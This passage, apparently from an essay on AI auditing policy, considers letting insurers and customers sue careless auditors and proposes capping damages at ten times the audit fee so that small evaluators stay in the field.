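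Finally, insurers and customers could have the right to sue an auditor whose careless report they relied on. An auditor would then have a direct stake in being right, as AIUC claims to have. But a firm that earned $50,000 from an audit might face a claim for millions, and small evaluators might leave the field. Those that stayed would probably prefer narrow questions they could answer safely, such as whether a developer followed its written policy, over harder ones, such as whether its model could escape control. Capping damages at ten times the fee would limit this problem. The firm would still risk $500,000 on a $50,000 audit, but one mistake would be less likely to bankrupt it.
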